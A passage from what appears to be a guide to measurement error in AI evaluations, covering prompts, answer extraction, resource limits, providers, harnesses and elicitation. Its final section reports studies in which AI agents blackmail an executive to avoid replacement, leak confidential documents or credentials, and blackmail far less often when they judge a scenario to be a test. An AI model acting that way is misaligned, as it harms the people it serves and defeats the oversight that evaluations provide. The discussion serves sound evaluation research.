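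Whether an extraction failure is a scoring error or a model error sometimes depends on what the score should describe. *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment* (2026) reports that most extraction failures on MATH came from replies without the required box around the final answer. Marking a correct unboxed answer as wrong is a scoring error if the score should describe mathematical ability, but the missing box is the model's error if the score should describe performance with software that reads only the box.

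### Reasoning models

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, seem less sensitive to the instructions around a question. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) gave eight of them 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test. One prompt asked for the answer, another assigned the role of an expert tutor and prescribed a method, and the third asked for only a single letter. Across the three prompts, GPT-5 scored 98.8%, 98.6% and 98.6%, and Claude Opus 4 scored 97.9%, 98.0% and 97.8%.

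Ku used equivalence tests, which can show that a difference is small enough to ignore. With a margin of 2 points, GPT-5 and Opus 4 passed every comparison between prompts, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 passed all but one. But these models had nearly perfect scores. GPT-5 got only about 12 questions wrong under the first prompt, so a better prompt could hardly have raised its score. The tests do rule out large losses from the three prompts, but the prompts could still have effects on harder questions that don't show up on these.

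The two small models in the test scored about 57% and 63%. Neither passed any of the equivalence comparisons, but their results were too noisy to show whether the prompt affects their scores. On a shorter test of 77 questions, one of them scored 53%, 60% and 70% under the three prompts, so an evaluator who stopped there would have reported a 17-point effect. On the 1,037 questions, the same model scored 63%, 62% and 63%.

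Ku's result for GPT-5 is compatible with the drops in *Brittlebench* because Ku let the model reason and varied the instructions, while Romanou and colleagues kept its reasoning to a minimum and altered the question. Both tests used models from 2025. *ThermoQA* (2026), a benchmark of thermodynamics problems, includes the newer Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but runs them all under one prompt and leaves prompt sensitivity to later work. It justifies this by citing an earlier study of 17 prompting strategies that found no consistent ranking among them. That finding is a reason to expect small effects, but an evaluator of a newer model should still try a few prompts before assuming the effects are small.

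### Choosing a set of prompts

The set should contain prompts that could plausibly have been used for the evaluation's purpose. To estimate average performance across users, it should include typing errors about as often as users make them. To compare results with those of other laboratories, it should contain instructions that other evaluators would write. Averaging over both kinds of prompt gives a figure that doesn't describe performance on either kind.

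Prompts written by a language model are easy to produce but may be too uniform. Romanou and colleagues suggest that paraphrasing a question with a model can make it easier, either because the paraphrase standardises the language or because models do better on text that models wrote. Including some prompts written by people guards against this.

Messing requires all variants to keep the same task, inserted content, answer format, amount of reasoning and scoring method. An evaluator who wants to know whether letters work better than numbers should test that as a separate factor, with an extraction rule suited to each format. Otherwise a failure of the extraction rule will look like an effect of wording.

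The evaluator should also fix the set of prompts before seeing any scores. Dropping a prompt because it scored badly makes the variation look smaller than it is. The evaluator may drop a prompt that breaks a requirement written down in advance, such as asking for a letter as the answer, but should mention this in the report.

A dozen prompts is often enough to estimate ordinary variation. On ARC-Challenge, Hua and colleagues got closely matching results from 12 templates and from more than 100. But if one plausible prompt in 20 causes a serious problem, a random set of 12 has a 54% chance of including none of them. Where such rare failures matter, PromptEval makes it practical to use hundreds of prompts.

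*The Wording Effect* (2026) describes BenchDrift, a tool that keeps every rewording that passes a check for unchanged meaning and reports the worst and best accuracy alongside the accuracy for the original wording. This shows readers where the published score falls in the range. The evaluator should also report the number of prompts and the standard deviation, because the gap between the worst and best scores widens as more prompts are added.

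### Auditing answer extraction

Extraction failures are common enough to change results, and they affect some models more than others. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) lists how often a set of text-matching rules failed to find an answer in models' replies. The table shows a selection of these failure rates, as percentages of replies.

| Model | ARC-Challenge | GPQA | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-3 7B | 0.0 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
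| Gemma-3 27B | 0.0 | 3.6 | 1.3 |
| Apertus 8B | 0.2 | 4.9 | 4.5 |
| Apertus 70B | 0.1 | 21.2 | 12.3 |
| Llama-3 3B | 8.1 | 32.4 | 47.4 |

An extraction rule that works on one benchmark can fail on another, as the results for Apertus 70B show. Its failure rate on GPQA was also four times that of the smaller model in the same family, so an evaluator can't assume that larger models avoid this problem. The cause of a failure may be trivial. *ABCD* (2026) reports that its first extraction rule worked on more than 95% of outputs for most models but on only about 70–80% for two DeepSeek models, mainly because those models left out spaces.

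Counting extraction failures will not catch answers that the extraction rule misreads. A rule that takes the first letter after the word "answer" would read "the answer is B" as I. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) describes a rule for a multilingual mathematics benchmark that treats every full stop as a decimal point and drops the zeros after it. In German, "1.000" means one thousand, so the rule would turn a correct 1.000 into 1. The model would seem worse at mathematics in German than it is, and every rerun would repeat the error.

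The audit therefore has to include reading replies. *GEMS* (2026) offers a simple way to sort those that a program has marked wrong:

- The correct answer is there, but the rule missed it. Count it as right.
- The reply hit the length limit before giving an answer. Count it as wrong, and report how many there were.
- The reply gives a wrong answer. Count it as wrong.

If the evaluator checks only the answers marked wrong, corrections can only raise the score. The evaluator should also read a random sample of the answers marked right, because an extraction rule can pick up the correct letter from a reply whose final choice was a different one. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) describes a check of 500 replies across tasks and model families. The extraction rules found an answer in 98.7% of them and had a false positive rate of 0.9%.

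The sample should cover every model and prompt, since a fault may affect only one model or one prompt. For *EuroLLM-22B* (2026), an annotator marked 100 replies from each of four benchmarks for each model, 1,200 in all, and the developers calculated how well text-matching rules and a judge model correlated with the human marks. Counting the errors in each direction is more useful, because a correlation doesn't show whether a method is too strict or too lenient. If the evaluator finds no misread answers in 100 random replies, the true rate of misread answers could still be as high as 3%. With 300 replies and no misread answers, that limit falls to 1%.

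When the audit finds a fault, the evaluator should correct the rule and rescore the saved replies of every model. Using a language model alongside the rules to extract answers can help. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) describes a two-stage procedure in which text-matching rules look for an answer, then GPT-4o-mini extracts a letter from the reply, with the question as context. The procedure uses GPT-4o-mini's answer first and the rules' answer as a fallback. The evaluator should audit the language model's extractions in the same way as those from the rules.

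The evaluator must also decide how to score replies with no extractable answer. Suppose a model is asked 1,000 four-option questions and gets 700 right and 200 wrong, with no extractable answer to the other 100. Counting the missing answers as wrong gives an accuracy of 70%. Picking an option at random for each, as *ABCD* does, gives about 72.5%. Leaving them out gives 77.8%.

*Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* excludes replies with no readable answer, arguing that the failures were genuine faults of the models, such as contradictory answers or endless repetition. That is a better argument for counting them as wrong. The choice hardly matters when it affects only 1.3% of replies. But at the failure rate of Apertus 70B on GPQA, a model that got 40% of its readable answers right would score 40% if the unreadable replies were excluded and 31.5% if they were counted as wrong.

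## Hardware, time limits, model serving and the agent harness

Rescoring saved replies can correct a faulty extraction rule, but it can't show what a model would have written with more memory, more time or a better record of its earlier steps, because those factors affect the model while it is working. They matter most for agents, which run programs, wait for the results and build on them, so one crash or slow reply can spoil every later step.

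### An experiment with memory limits

Terminal-Bench 2.0 recommends an amount of processing power and memory for each task. When Anthropic ran the benchmark on its own cluster, its scores didn't match the official leaderboard. Errors in the cluster caused as many as 6% of tasks to fail, and most of these errors were unrelated to the model's ability.

The problem was how the cluster enforced the recommendations. Each task runs in a container, an isolated environment on a shared machine, and the software that manages containers has two memory settings. The *guaranteed allocation* is the amount it reserves for the container in advance, and the *kill limit* is the amount at which it shuts the container down. Anthropic's cluster used the recommended figure for both, so a container that exceeded it even for a moment was shut down and the agent's work was lost. The leaderboard runs on a different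 provider's system, which lets containers exceed their allocation temporarily.

To measure the effect of resource limits, Anthropic ran one Claude model with the same harness and tasks under six resource settings. The strictest, 1x, enforced the recommended amounts exactly, and the loosest had no cap. The table shows the three settings for which Anthropic gives error rates.

| Resources allowed | Attempts lost to infrastructure errors | Score compared with 1x |
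|---|---|---|
| 1x (strict) | 5.8% | – |
| 3x | 2.1% | No clear change (p = 0.40) |
| No cap | 0.5% | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

A p-value of 0.40 means that if the extra resources had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large 40% of the time. Anthropic says the score stayed flat because most of the attempts that crashed at 1x were not on their way to a correct solution when they hit the limit, and would have failed anyway.

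The score rose by about 6 points from 1x to no cap. Almost 4 of those points came between 3x and no cap, which leaves about 2 for the step from 1x to 3x. A gain of that size would result if roughly half of the attempts that no longer crashed had succeeded. The experiment was too noisy to confirm such a gain or rule it out, so the flat score up to 3x doesn't show that the effect was zero.

Above 3x, the score rose by almost 4 points, while infrastructure errors fell by another 1.6 points. Even if every attempt saved from a crash had succeeded, that would explain only 1.6 points of the gain. Anthropic attributes the rest to approaches that work only with generous resources, such as installing large packages or running test suites that need a lot of memory.

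A tight memory limit can distort comparisons between models. One task asks the agent to fit a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how variables depend on one another. Some models start by installing the usual Python packages for data science, and under a tight limit the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the agent has written any of its solution. Other models write the mathematics from scratch and need much less memory. Tightening the limit therefore lowers the scores of some models and not others. Anthropic found that the effect had the same direction in several of its own models, though its size varied. The company has not rigorously tested other companies' models.

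The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where tasks need less memory. Anthropic ran 227 problems ten times each at several memory levels. The score rose with each increase and was 1.54 points higher at five times the baseline memory.

### Choosing the guaranteed allocation and the kill limit

Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify a guaranteed allocation and a separate kill limit for each task, with a gap between them to allow for brief peaks in memory use. The gap should be small enough that scores at the two limits differ only by noise. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, Anthropic considers it reasonable to set the kill limit at three times the recommended amount, since this removed about two-thirds of the infrastructure errors without clearly changing the score.

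"Within noise" is a weak criterion by itself because it depends on how many runs the evaluator did. With two or three runs at each limit, there is so much noise that almost any kill limit would pass. It's better to decide beforehand how large a difference would matter, say 2 points, and then do enough runs to show that the real difference is smaller, as Ku did for prompts using equivalence tests.

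The right limit also depends on what the evaluator wants to measure. To measure the model's best performance, the evaluator should keep raising the limit until the score stops rising. To measure how the model performs on a company's own machines, the evaluator should match the limits to those machines and include out-of-memory failures in the score.

Anthropic advises readers to be sceptical of leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the setups are documented and matched. This threshold comes mainly from Terminal-Bench, where scores differed by just under 2 points across moderate settings and by 6 between the extremes. It is a starting point for similar benchmarks, but benchmarks with heavier tasks could need a higher threshold.

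### Time limits and slow replies

A time limit usually includes the time an agent spends waiting for the service that runs the model. Suppose an agent calls the model 60 times during a task. If each reply takes 20 seconds, the calls take 20 minutes. If each takes 35 seconds because the service is busy, they take 35 minutes. Under a 30-minute limit, the agent passes in the first case and fails in the second, even if the model's replies are identical.

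Anthropic noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day, probably because replies take longer when traffic is heavy, but it did not measure the effect. A model developer can reserve hardware for its own evaluations, which outside evaluators usually can't do. The same 30-minute limit may therefore be stricter for outside evaluators, which would lower their scores even though the model is the same.

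An evaluator can avoid much of this by limiting the number of steps or tokens instead of the time, or by stopping the clock while the agent waits for a reply. Neither is appropriate if the score should describe what the agent can finish in half an hour of real time. Delays are then part of the measurement, and the evaluator should spread the runs over different hours and days to include typical delays.

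### Why temperature zero doesn't give identical answers

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) showed in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* that the same prompt often produces different answers even at temperature zero, where a model always picks the most probable next token. They traced the differences to rounding.

Most evaluators run models in a number format called BF16, which uses 16 bits per number. Just above 1, the next number that BF16 can store is about 1.0078, so anything in between has to be rounded. Take the sum of 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1:

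- Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043. Adding 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078.
- Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives 1.0016, which rounds down to 1. Adding 0.0027 gives 1.0027, which also rounds down to 1.

A graphics processor (GPU) splits long sums into parts that it calculates at the same time. The order of the additions depends on the type and number of GPUs and on the *batch size*, the number of requests they process together. On a shared service, the batch size can depend on how many other customers are sending requests.

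These differences are tiny, but they can decide which token ranks first when two are almost tied. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, but 46.64% and 46.65% in another. The two answers used different words at that point, so the model generated the rest of each answer from different preceding text.

Yuan and colleagues tested four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters under 12 settings, combining two GPU types, two GPU counts and three batch sizes. The table shows the standard deviation of the score across these settings, in points. FP32 is a 32-bit format with much smaller rounding errors. AIME 2024 has 30 competition problems and MATH500 has 500.

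| Model | AIME 2024, BF16 | AIME 2024, FP32 | MATH500, BF16 | MATH500, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

Yuan and colleagues summarise the largest result as "up to 9% variation in accuracy". This figure is a standard deviation, though it is easy to misread as the gap between the best and worst settings. With 12 settings, a standard deviation of 9.15 points requires that gap to be at least 17 points.

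That result comes from a test of only 30 questions, though. If each question independently had an even chance of being answered correctly under every setting, the standard deviation of the score would be 9.1 points on 30 questions and 2.2 points on 500. Rounding changes individual answers in both directions, so its effect on the score shrinks as the number of questions grows, much like rerun noise. An evaluator with several hundred questions can more realistically expect an effect of about 1 point than 9. The experiment didn't include larger models, which may behave differently.

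Rounding also changed the length of the answers. For the two DeepSeek models on AIME 2024, the standard deviation of answer length for a given question across the settings averaged more than 9,000 tokens. Longer answers are more likely to hit a length or time limit, so a rounding difference can make the model lose a mark even if its reasoning was sound.

FP32 nearly eliminates these differences but doubles memory use and running time. Yuan and colleagues' compromise, LayerCast, stores the model in BF16 and converts each part to FP32 just before using it. It was almost as stable as FP32 and used 34% less memory. Both options require evaluators to run the model on their own machines.

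Other evaluators can run the model several times at a normal temperature and average the results. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on AIME 2024, averaging 16 runs under each setting reduced the standard deviation between settings to 1.7 points, and averaging 64 reduced it to 0.4. With 64 runs in FP32, the standard deviation was 0.7 points, so the more precise format no longer had a visible advantage.

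### The same open model from different providers

The same open model can score differently depending on which company hosts it. Epoch AI ran several open models on GPQA-Diamond through different providers, kept everything else the same and averaged four runs. Every model's score varied by provider.

Much of the difference came from faults that can only lower a score. Some providers rejected requests because too many had arrived at once. Others returned empty replies or cut replies off before they reached the length limit. A few requests timed out after ten minutes. Epoch AI left several providers out of the GPQA-Diamond test because the open model gpt-oss-120B needs more than 32,000 tokens for some answers, and those providers had a lower cap.

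Providers had more trouble serving GLM-4.6, which was new at the time, than established models such as Qwen3. This is a problem for evaluators because demand for independent scores is highest just after a release, when serving faults are most likely.

The evaluator's rule for counting failed requests can affect a score as much as the faults themselves. In this test, Epoch AI retried a failed request up to three times and marked the item wrong if the retries also failed, because it wanted to see the provider's effect. If a model would get 80% of the items right but requests for a random 5% of items still fail after the retries, that rule gives a score of 76%. Epoch AI resolves the errors before it publishes scores as measurements of models, except in extreme cases.

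The client software between the evaluator and the provider can also lower a score. Many providers accept requests in the format of OpenAI's older Chat Completions interface. This format makes it easy to test many models with the same code, but it may not support all of a model's features. Epoch AI cites two developers' figures for the effect on scores. OpenAI reported improvements of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified with its newer Responses interface. MiniMax reported a difference of 23 points on tau-bench, a test of customer service agents, between its own interface and the standard one. Both companies benefit when evaluators use their interfaces, so an evaluator should check such figures on a few tasks before relying on them.

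A small score gap between two providers is weak evidence of a fault. GPQA-Diamond, for example, has only 198 questions, and when Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature for gpt-oss, scores between 74% and 80% were not significantly different. Counting empty replies, cut-off replies and error messages is a more reliable way to find a bad provider. The developer's own service can be a reference, although its data protection may be too weak for a private benchmark.

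### Rerun noise in agent evaluations

An agent's score varies from run to run even when the hardware, provider and harness are fixed. Bjarnason and colleagues ran each combination of three open models, two harnesses and two temperatures ten times on the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 120 runs and 60,000 attempts. They report gaps of 2.2 to 6.0 points between the highest and lowest of ten runs. The standard deviations ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. At that median, two runs of the same agent will differ by 2 points or more about a third of the time.

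Two runs of the same agent on a task in Django, a Python web framework, show how such differences arise. At temperature zero, both runs produced the same first 93 tokens. Then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run searched a single file, put the new code in the wrong place and failed. The second searched a whole directory, found the right place and succeeded.

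Setting the temperature to zero did not reduce the noise for any of the agents, and it increased the noise for some. It could also lower the score. In a simple harness called nano-agent, the coding model DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero, with a standard deviation of 1.0 percentage points in both cases.

The usual standard error already includes rerun noise. For DeepSWE-preview in the other harness, R2E-Gym, the average score was 34.4%, which gives a standard error of 2.1 points for a single run of 500 tasks. The standard deviation between reruns was 1.5 points, so about half of the variance comes from rerun noise and the rest from the choice of tasks. The problem arises when reports give a single score without an error bar and readers treat a 2-point gap as progress.

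To estimate how many runs are enough, Bjarnason and colleagues use the formula

n = 2 × ( (1.96 + 0.84) × σ / Δ )²,

where σ is the standard deviation between runs, Δ is the smallest difference the evaluator wants to detect, and n is the number of runs for each agent. The constants correspond to a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With σ at 1.5 points, detecting a difference of 2 points takes 9 runs per agent, and detecting 1 point takes 36. The formula counts only rerun noise, so the result applies to those 500 tasks.

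Rerun noise also makes Anthropic's SWE-bench result less certain. If its agent was as variable as the median agent here, the difference between two averages of 2,270 attempts has a standard error of about 1 point. The 1.54-point gain from extra memory is then plausible but not firmly established, although the steady rise across memory levels supports it.

### The same model in two harnesses

Changing the harness can change scores much more than rerunning the evaluation does. The table shows the average scores that Bjarnason and colleagues measured at each model's recommended temperature.

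| Model | nano-agent | R2E-Gym |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 16.4% | 23.9% |
| DeepSWE-preview | 31.4% | 34.4% |
| Devstral-2 | 63.5% | 34.9% |

Devstral-2 solved twice as many tasks as DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, but the two were practically tied in R2E-Gym. This may be partly because DeepSWE-preview was trained to code in R2E-Gym. The harnesses also allowed different numbers of tool calls per task, up to 500 in nano-agent and 100 in R2E-Gym, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of this limit from that of other differences. On the same benchmark, Epoch AI found shifts between harnesses of up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, a stronger model, and up to 11% for GPT-5.

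In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported an even larger difference, with the model's best score at 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another. ARC Prize is the foundation behind ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of turn-based puzzle games. The games come without instructions, so an agent has to work out the rules and goal by playing. The score compares the number of actions the agent needs with the number people needed.

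What the harness lets the model remember is therefore crucial, as OpenAI had found two months earlier with a previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes two features of the official harness that made learning difficult:

- After every action, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn.
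- When the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness deleted the oldest part, and the model lost its early observations.

OpenAI built a version that kept the reasoning and replaced deletion with *compaction*, which summarises a long history. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens. These results were reported by the model's developer, and the 38.3% score doesn't separate the effects of the two changes.

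ARC Prize's tests of GPT-6 Astra provide stronger evidence, because ARC Prize ran both harnesses itself on games that are not public. Its Standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface, and a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses the model developer's memory features, which for GPT-6 Astra are retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra with both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort.

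| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores were measured at different effort levels. With both harnesses at maximum effort, the gap is 36 points. The Provider Adapter runs were also 34% to 60% cheaper at every effort level.

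The effect of reasoning effort also depends on the harness. It changed the score by up to 45 points in the Standard harness but by only 3 points in the Provider Adapter. An evaluator who used only the Standard harness would have concluded that the model needs a lot of reasoning to play these games, when it needed hardly any with a better memory. Oddly, the model did better in the Standard harness with no reasoning than with low effort. ARC Prize gives no explanation or error bars, so it's unclear how much of that gap is noise.

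### Why both ARC-AGI-3 scores can be valid

ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models under one minimal interface, and the Provider Adapter to measure how well a model does with the features its developer built for it, which is closer to what a customer would get. Its testing policy now defines the two as separate conditions, and its leaderboard will label them.

According to The Decoder, ARC Prize originally excluded special harnesses because it wanted to measure the intelligence of the model, not that of the people who built a system for a particular task. The concern was reasonable, since in one test Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-crafted harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one. It applies less to the Provider Adapter, because retained reasoning and compaction are general features that contain no knowledge of the games.

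Mixing the two conditions makes a comparison invalid. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that many reports, including TNW's own earlier coverage, compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Within that harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

The same harness may affect models differently. OpenAI trains its models to rely on their earlier reasoning, so a harness that discards that reasoning may lower their scores more than those of a model trained differently. The Standard scores are therefore a fair basis for claims about performance under that interface, but a weaker basis for claims about which model is more capable in general.

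### Weak elicitation lowers the score

*Elicitation* is the effort an evaluator puts into getting a model's best performance. If the score should describe the best that anyone can achieve with a model, weak elicitation causes an error in one direction only. Let f(c) be the model's true score under configuration c, and let M be the highest value of f(c) across all valid configurations. Then

f(c) − M ≤ 0

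for every configuration the evaluator could choose. A poor harness, a lost setting or a tight limit can put the result below M, but no valid configuration can have a true score above it.

Repeating the run doesn't reduce this error, because the error is systematic. Averaging over several harnesses doesn't help either, since the average can't exceed the best of them. The evaluator has to improve the configuration and see whether the score rises. A thousand reruns of GPT-5.6 Sol in the official harness would have given a very precise estimate of about 13% on the public games, but the model could reach at least 38%.

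A model may score low only because the evaluator didn't find the right setup. This matters in safety evaluations, where a low score may serve as evidence that the model lacks a dangerous ability. A high score does show that the model can do the tasks, provided the tasks and scoring are sound. The evaluator should therefore report the result as a minimum, along with how the score changed as elicitation improved. If the last improvement still added 10 points, another may raise the score further.

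The number of attempts is part of elicitation too. In R2E-Gym, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks on a single attempt. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that it would solve 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and 15.5% in all five. The relevant figure is 52.9% if the people an evaluator is concerned about can try repeatedly and recognise a success, but closer to 15.5% for a company that needs an agent to work every time.

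A measured score can still be higher than M, for instance if the evaluator reports the luckiest of many configurations or the agent finds the answers online. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two Stanford researchers whom TNW cites, use the term "benchmaxxing" for rerunning an evaluation under different conditions until the number improves. This can look the same as better elicitation from outside, but an evaluator can distinguish them by fixing the winning configuration and rerunning it on tasks that weren't used to choose it. The gain should persist if it came from better elicitation, but will mostly disappear if it came from luck.

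### Symptoms and checks

Problems with hardware, serving and harnesses often leave traces in the records of a run. The table lists common ones.

| Symptom | Possible cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Containers stop partway through a task | Kill limit too low | Look for out-of-memory errors and rerun those tasks with a higher limit |
| Scores change with the hour or day | Slow replies and timeouts | Compare reply times and the number of timeouts between runs |
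| Many empty or cut-off replies | Fault or low output cap at the provider | Send the same items to another provider |
| The agent keeps rediscovering the same facts | Harness discards earlier reasoning or actions | Read exactly what the harness sends to the model late in a task |
| An independent score is far below the developer's | Different harness, client software or limits | Rerun some tasks with the developer's recommended settings |

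The evaluator should start with the error logs, group all failures by cause (such as wrong answer, out of memory, timeout, provider error or length limit), and count each group separately for every model. If provider errors account for 1% of one model's attempts and 6% of another's, the comparison is unfair even if the overall scores look reasonable. The evaluator should rerun attempts that failed for reasons unrelated to the model. If that isn't possible, the evaluator can still bound their effect on the score.

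Checking whether the same tasks fail each time can also help identify the cause. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) recommends running every task several times, and the Princeton researchers use five runs. A task that fails in every run may be too hard for the model, broken, or in need of more memory than the limit allows, while one that fails in two runs out of five points to rerun noise or an unreliable service.

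The Princeton researchers also deliberately cause faults, such as provider errors and timeouts, to see how well agents cope. The same method can test the evaluation software. An evaluator can block the connection to the model during a few practice tasks and check the log. If the log lists those tasks as wrong answers, real connection failures in the main run would also go unnoticed.

Spreading runs over several days samples variation in traffic and reply times. Ten runs on a single afternoon share the same conditions, so their scores may agree closely and all be too low. For coding evaluations that will be made public, Anthropic recommends runs on different days and at different times of day.

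Finally, the evaluator should repeat part of the evaluation at the lowest and highest reasonable value of each important limit, including memory, time and reply length. Using the same tasks at both values prevents differences in task difficulty from affecting the comparison, but scores still vary between runs. On 500 tasks with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, one run at each value gives a difference with a standard error of 2.1 points, which could easily hide an effect of 3 points. Ten runs at each value reduce the standard error to 0.7 points. If the score is clearly higher at the upper value, the evaluator should read the attempts that succeeded only at that value to find out whether the higher limit prevented crashes or allowed a different solution.

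## Test conditions in evaluations of how a model behaves

Some evaluations measure how often an agent does something it shouldn't, such as leaking private data or acting outside its instructions. The result is a rate, for example the share of runs in which the agent emailed a password to a stranger.

The rate at which a model shows a behaviour depends more on test conditions than a knowledge score does. The correct answer to an exam question stays the same when someone rewords the instructions, and Ku found that GPT-5's score moved by only 0.2 points across three quite different prompts. An agent, however, can leak a password only if it comes across one and has a tool for sending it. Whether it does so may also depend on its goal, what people in the scenario tell it and which safeguards are switched on. Changing one of these conditions can move the rate by tens of percentage points, so "the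 agent leaks data in 30% of runs" means little unless the evaluator also describes the conditions.

### Changing the goal or the threat

Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* (2025) tested 16 models, each as an agent that reads a fictional company's emails and can send its own. The emails show that an executive is having an affair and plans to replace the model that day. Anthropic counted how often each model tried to blackmail the executive in 100 runs of each version of the scenario.

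In one version, Anthropic told the model to promote American interests, and the company was moving away from that goal. In another, the model had no assigned goal, and the executive wrote that its replacement would have the same priorities. The table shows the blackmail rates for six of the models.

| Model | Replacement threat and goal conflict | Replacement threat only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
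| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% |

In a control version with neither the threat nor the conflict, no model blackmailed anyone. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 look equally prone to blackmail in the first column but very different in the second. An evaluator who ran only the first version would have missed this large interaction between model and scenario.

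Anthropic set these conditions itself, so its changes caused the differences in rates between versions. But the second version both drops the goal and describes the replacement differently, and the rates don't show which edit had the larger effect.

Other experiments changed fewer conditions at a time. In one, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 one of eight goals and a chance to leak confidential documents to a rival company, with no threat of replacement. Its leak rate was 84% when the goal was to protect individual autonomy, 57% when it was to serve American interests and 2% when it was to put ethical principles first. In another, adding direct instructions against the harmful behaviours lowered Opus 4's blackmail rate from 96% to 37%. The same change lowered its leak rate from 96% to 75% in a version with both a threat of replacement and a goal conflict.

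The 96% shows that the model can resort to blackmail under pressure, but none of these figures estimates how often an agent in a real office would do so. Anthropic revised the scenario repeatedly to make harmful behaviour more likely in two Claude models, and wrote the emails to suggest that honest alternatives would fail. At the time, it knew of no such case in real use. The ranking of models is also uncertain, because Anthropic didn't search for scenarios that would have the same effect on other companies' models. Llama 4 Maverick never blackmailed under the original prompt but did so in 12% of runs after a small addition to it.

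Finding no blackmail in 100 runs is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. A rate that high would be a serious problem in a product that handles thousands of such situations.

### Sorting runs by what the model said

A model that recognises a test may behave differently than it would in real use. To study this, Anthropic added a notice to the blackmail scenario telling Claude Opus 4 that it was in either an evaluation or a real deployment and should first consider which. Anthropic then sorted 500 runs by the model's stated conclusion.

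| What the model stated | Share of runs | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|---|
| The scenario is real | 21.4% | 55.1% |
| The scenario is an evaluation | 64.8% | 6.5% |
| No conclusion | 13.8% | Not given |

The comparison can't show that the gap of 49 points is the effect of believing that the scenario is real. The model's own reasoning, not Anthropic, determined which of the first two groups a run fell into, so something else in that reasoning could explain both the conclusion and the behaviour. For example, close analysis of the emails might lead both to the conclusion that they are contrived and to the judgement that blackmail is wrong. Reasoning that was already heading towards blackmail might describe the scenario as real along the way. Anthropic also warns that a model's stated reasoning may not reflect what produces its output.

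Anthropic did set one condition, the notice. Blackmail occurred in about 59 of the runs in the first group and 21 in the second. The overall rate with the notice was between 16% and 30%, depending on what happened in the 69 runs without a conclusion. Without the notice, Opus 4's rate was at least 86% in both versions with a replacement threat. If nothing else in the prompt differed, raising the question of a test lowered the rate by at least 56 percentage points. The notice could have made the model suspect a test or just deliberate for longer, so even this drop doesn't show how much the model's belief mattered.

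To measure the effect of a realism cue, such as an obviously fake company name, an evaluator should write two versions of the scenario, one with the cue and one without, and assign runs to them at random. The comparison should include every run, whether or not the model mentions a test.

Discarding the runs in which the model mentions a test is a weaker method. For a later audit, Anthropic chose its main case studies from transcripts in which the model didn't say it was being evaluated, but cautioned that this was far from enough to rule out subtler awareness. Discarding runs also leaves a sample selected by what the model wrote in its reasoning.

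### The same agent in different office tasks

Rates vary widely even in ordinary tasks with no threat and no attacker. In June 2026, Baek, Noh and colleagues tested three models on 12 tasks, such as preparing for a new employee's arrival or handling a refund, in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*. The AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea each ran every model ten times per task. A run counted as fully safe if it met every safety criterion for the task, such as including no access key in any email.

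In the Korean institute's runs, one model was fully safe in all ten attempts at answering a customer's delivery enquiry, but in only one of ten attempts at a security task, which required writing public reports from records that contained credentials and network addresses. All three models got nearly everything right in the security task apart from the data handling, so a test of capability alone would have missed the problem.

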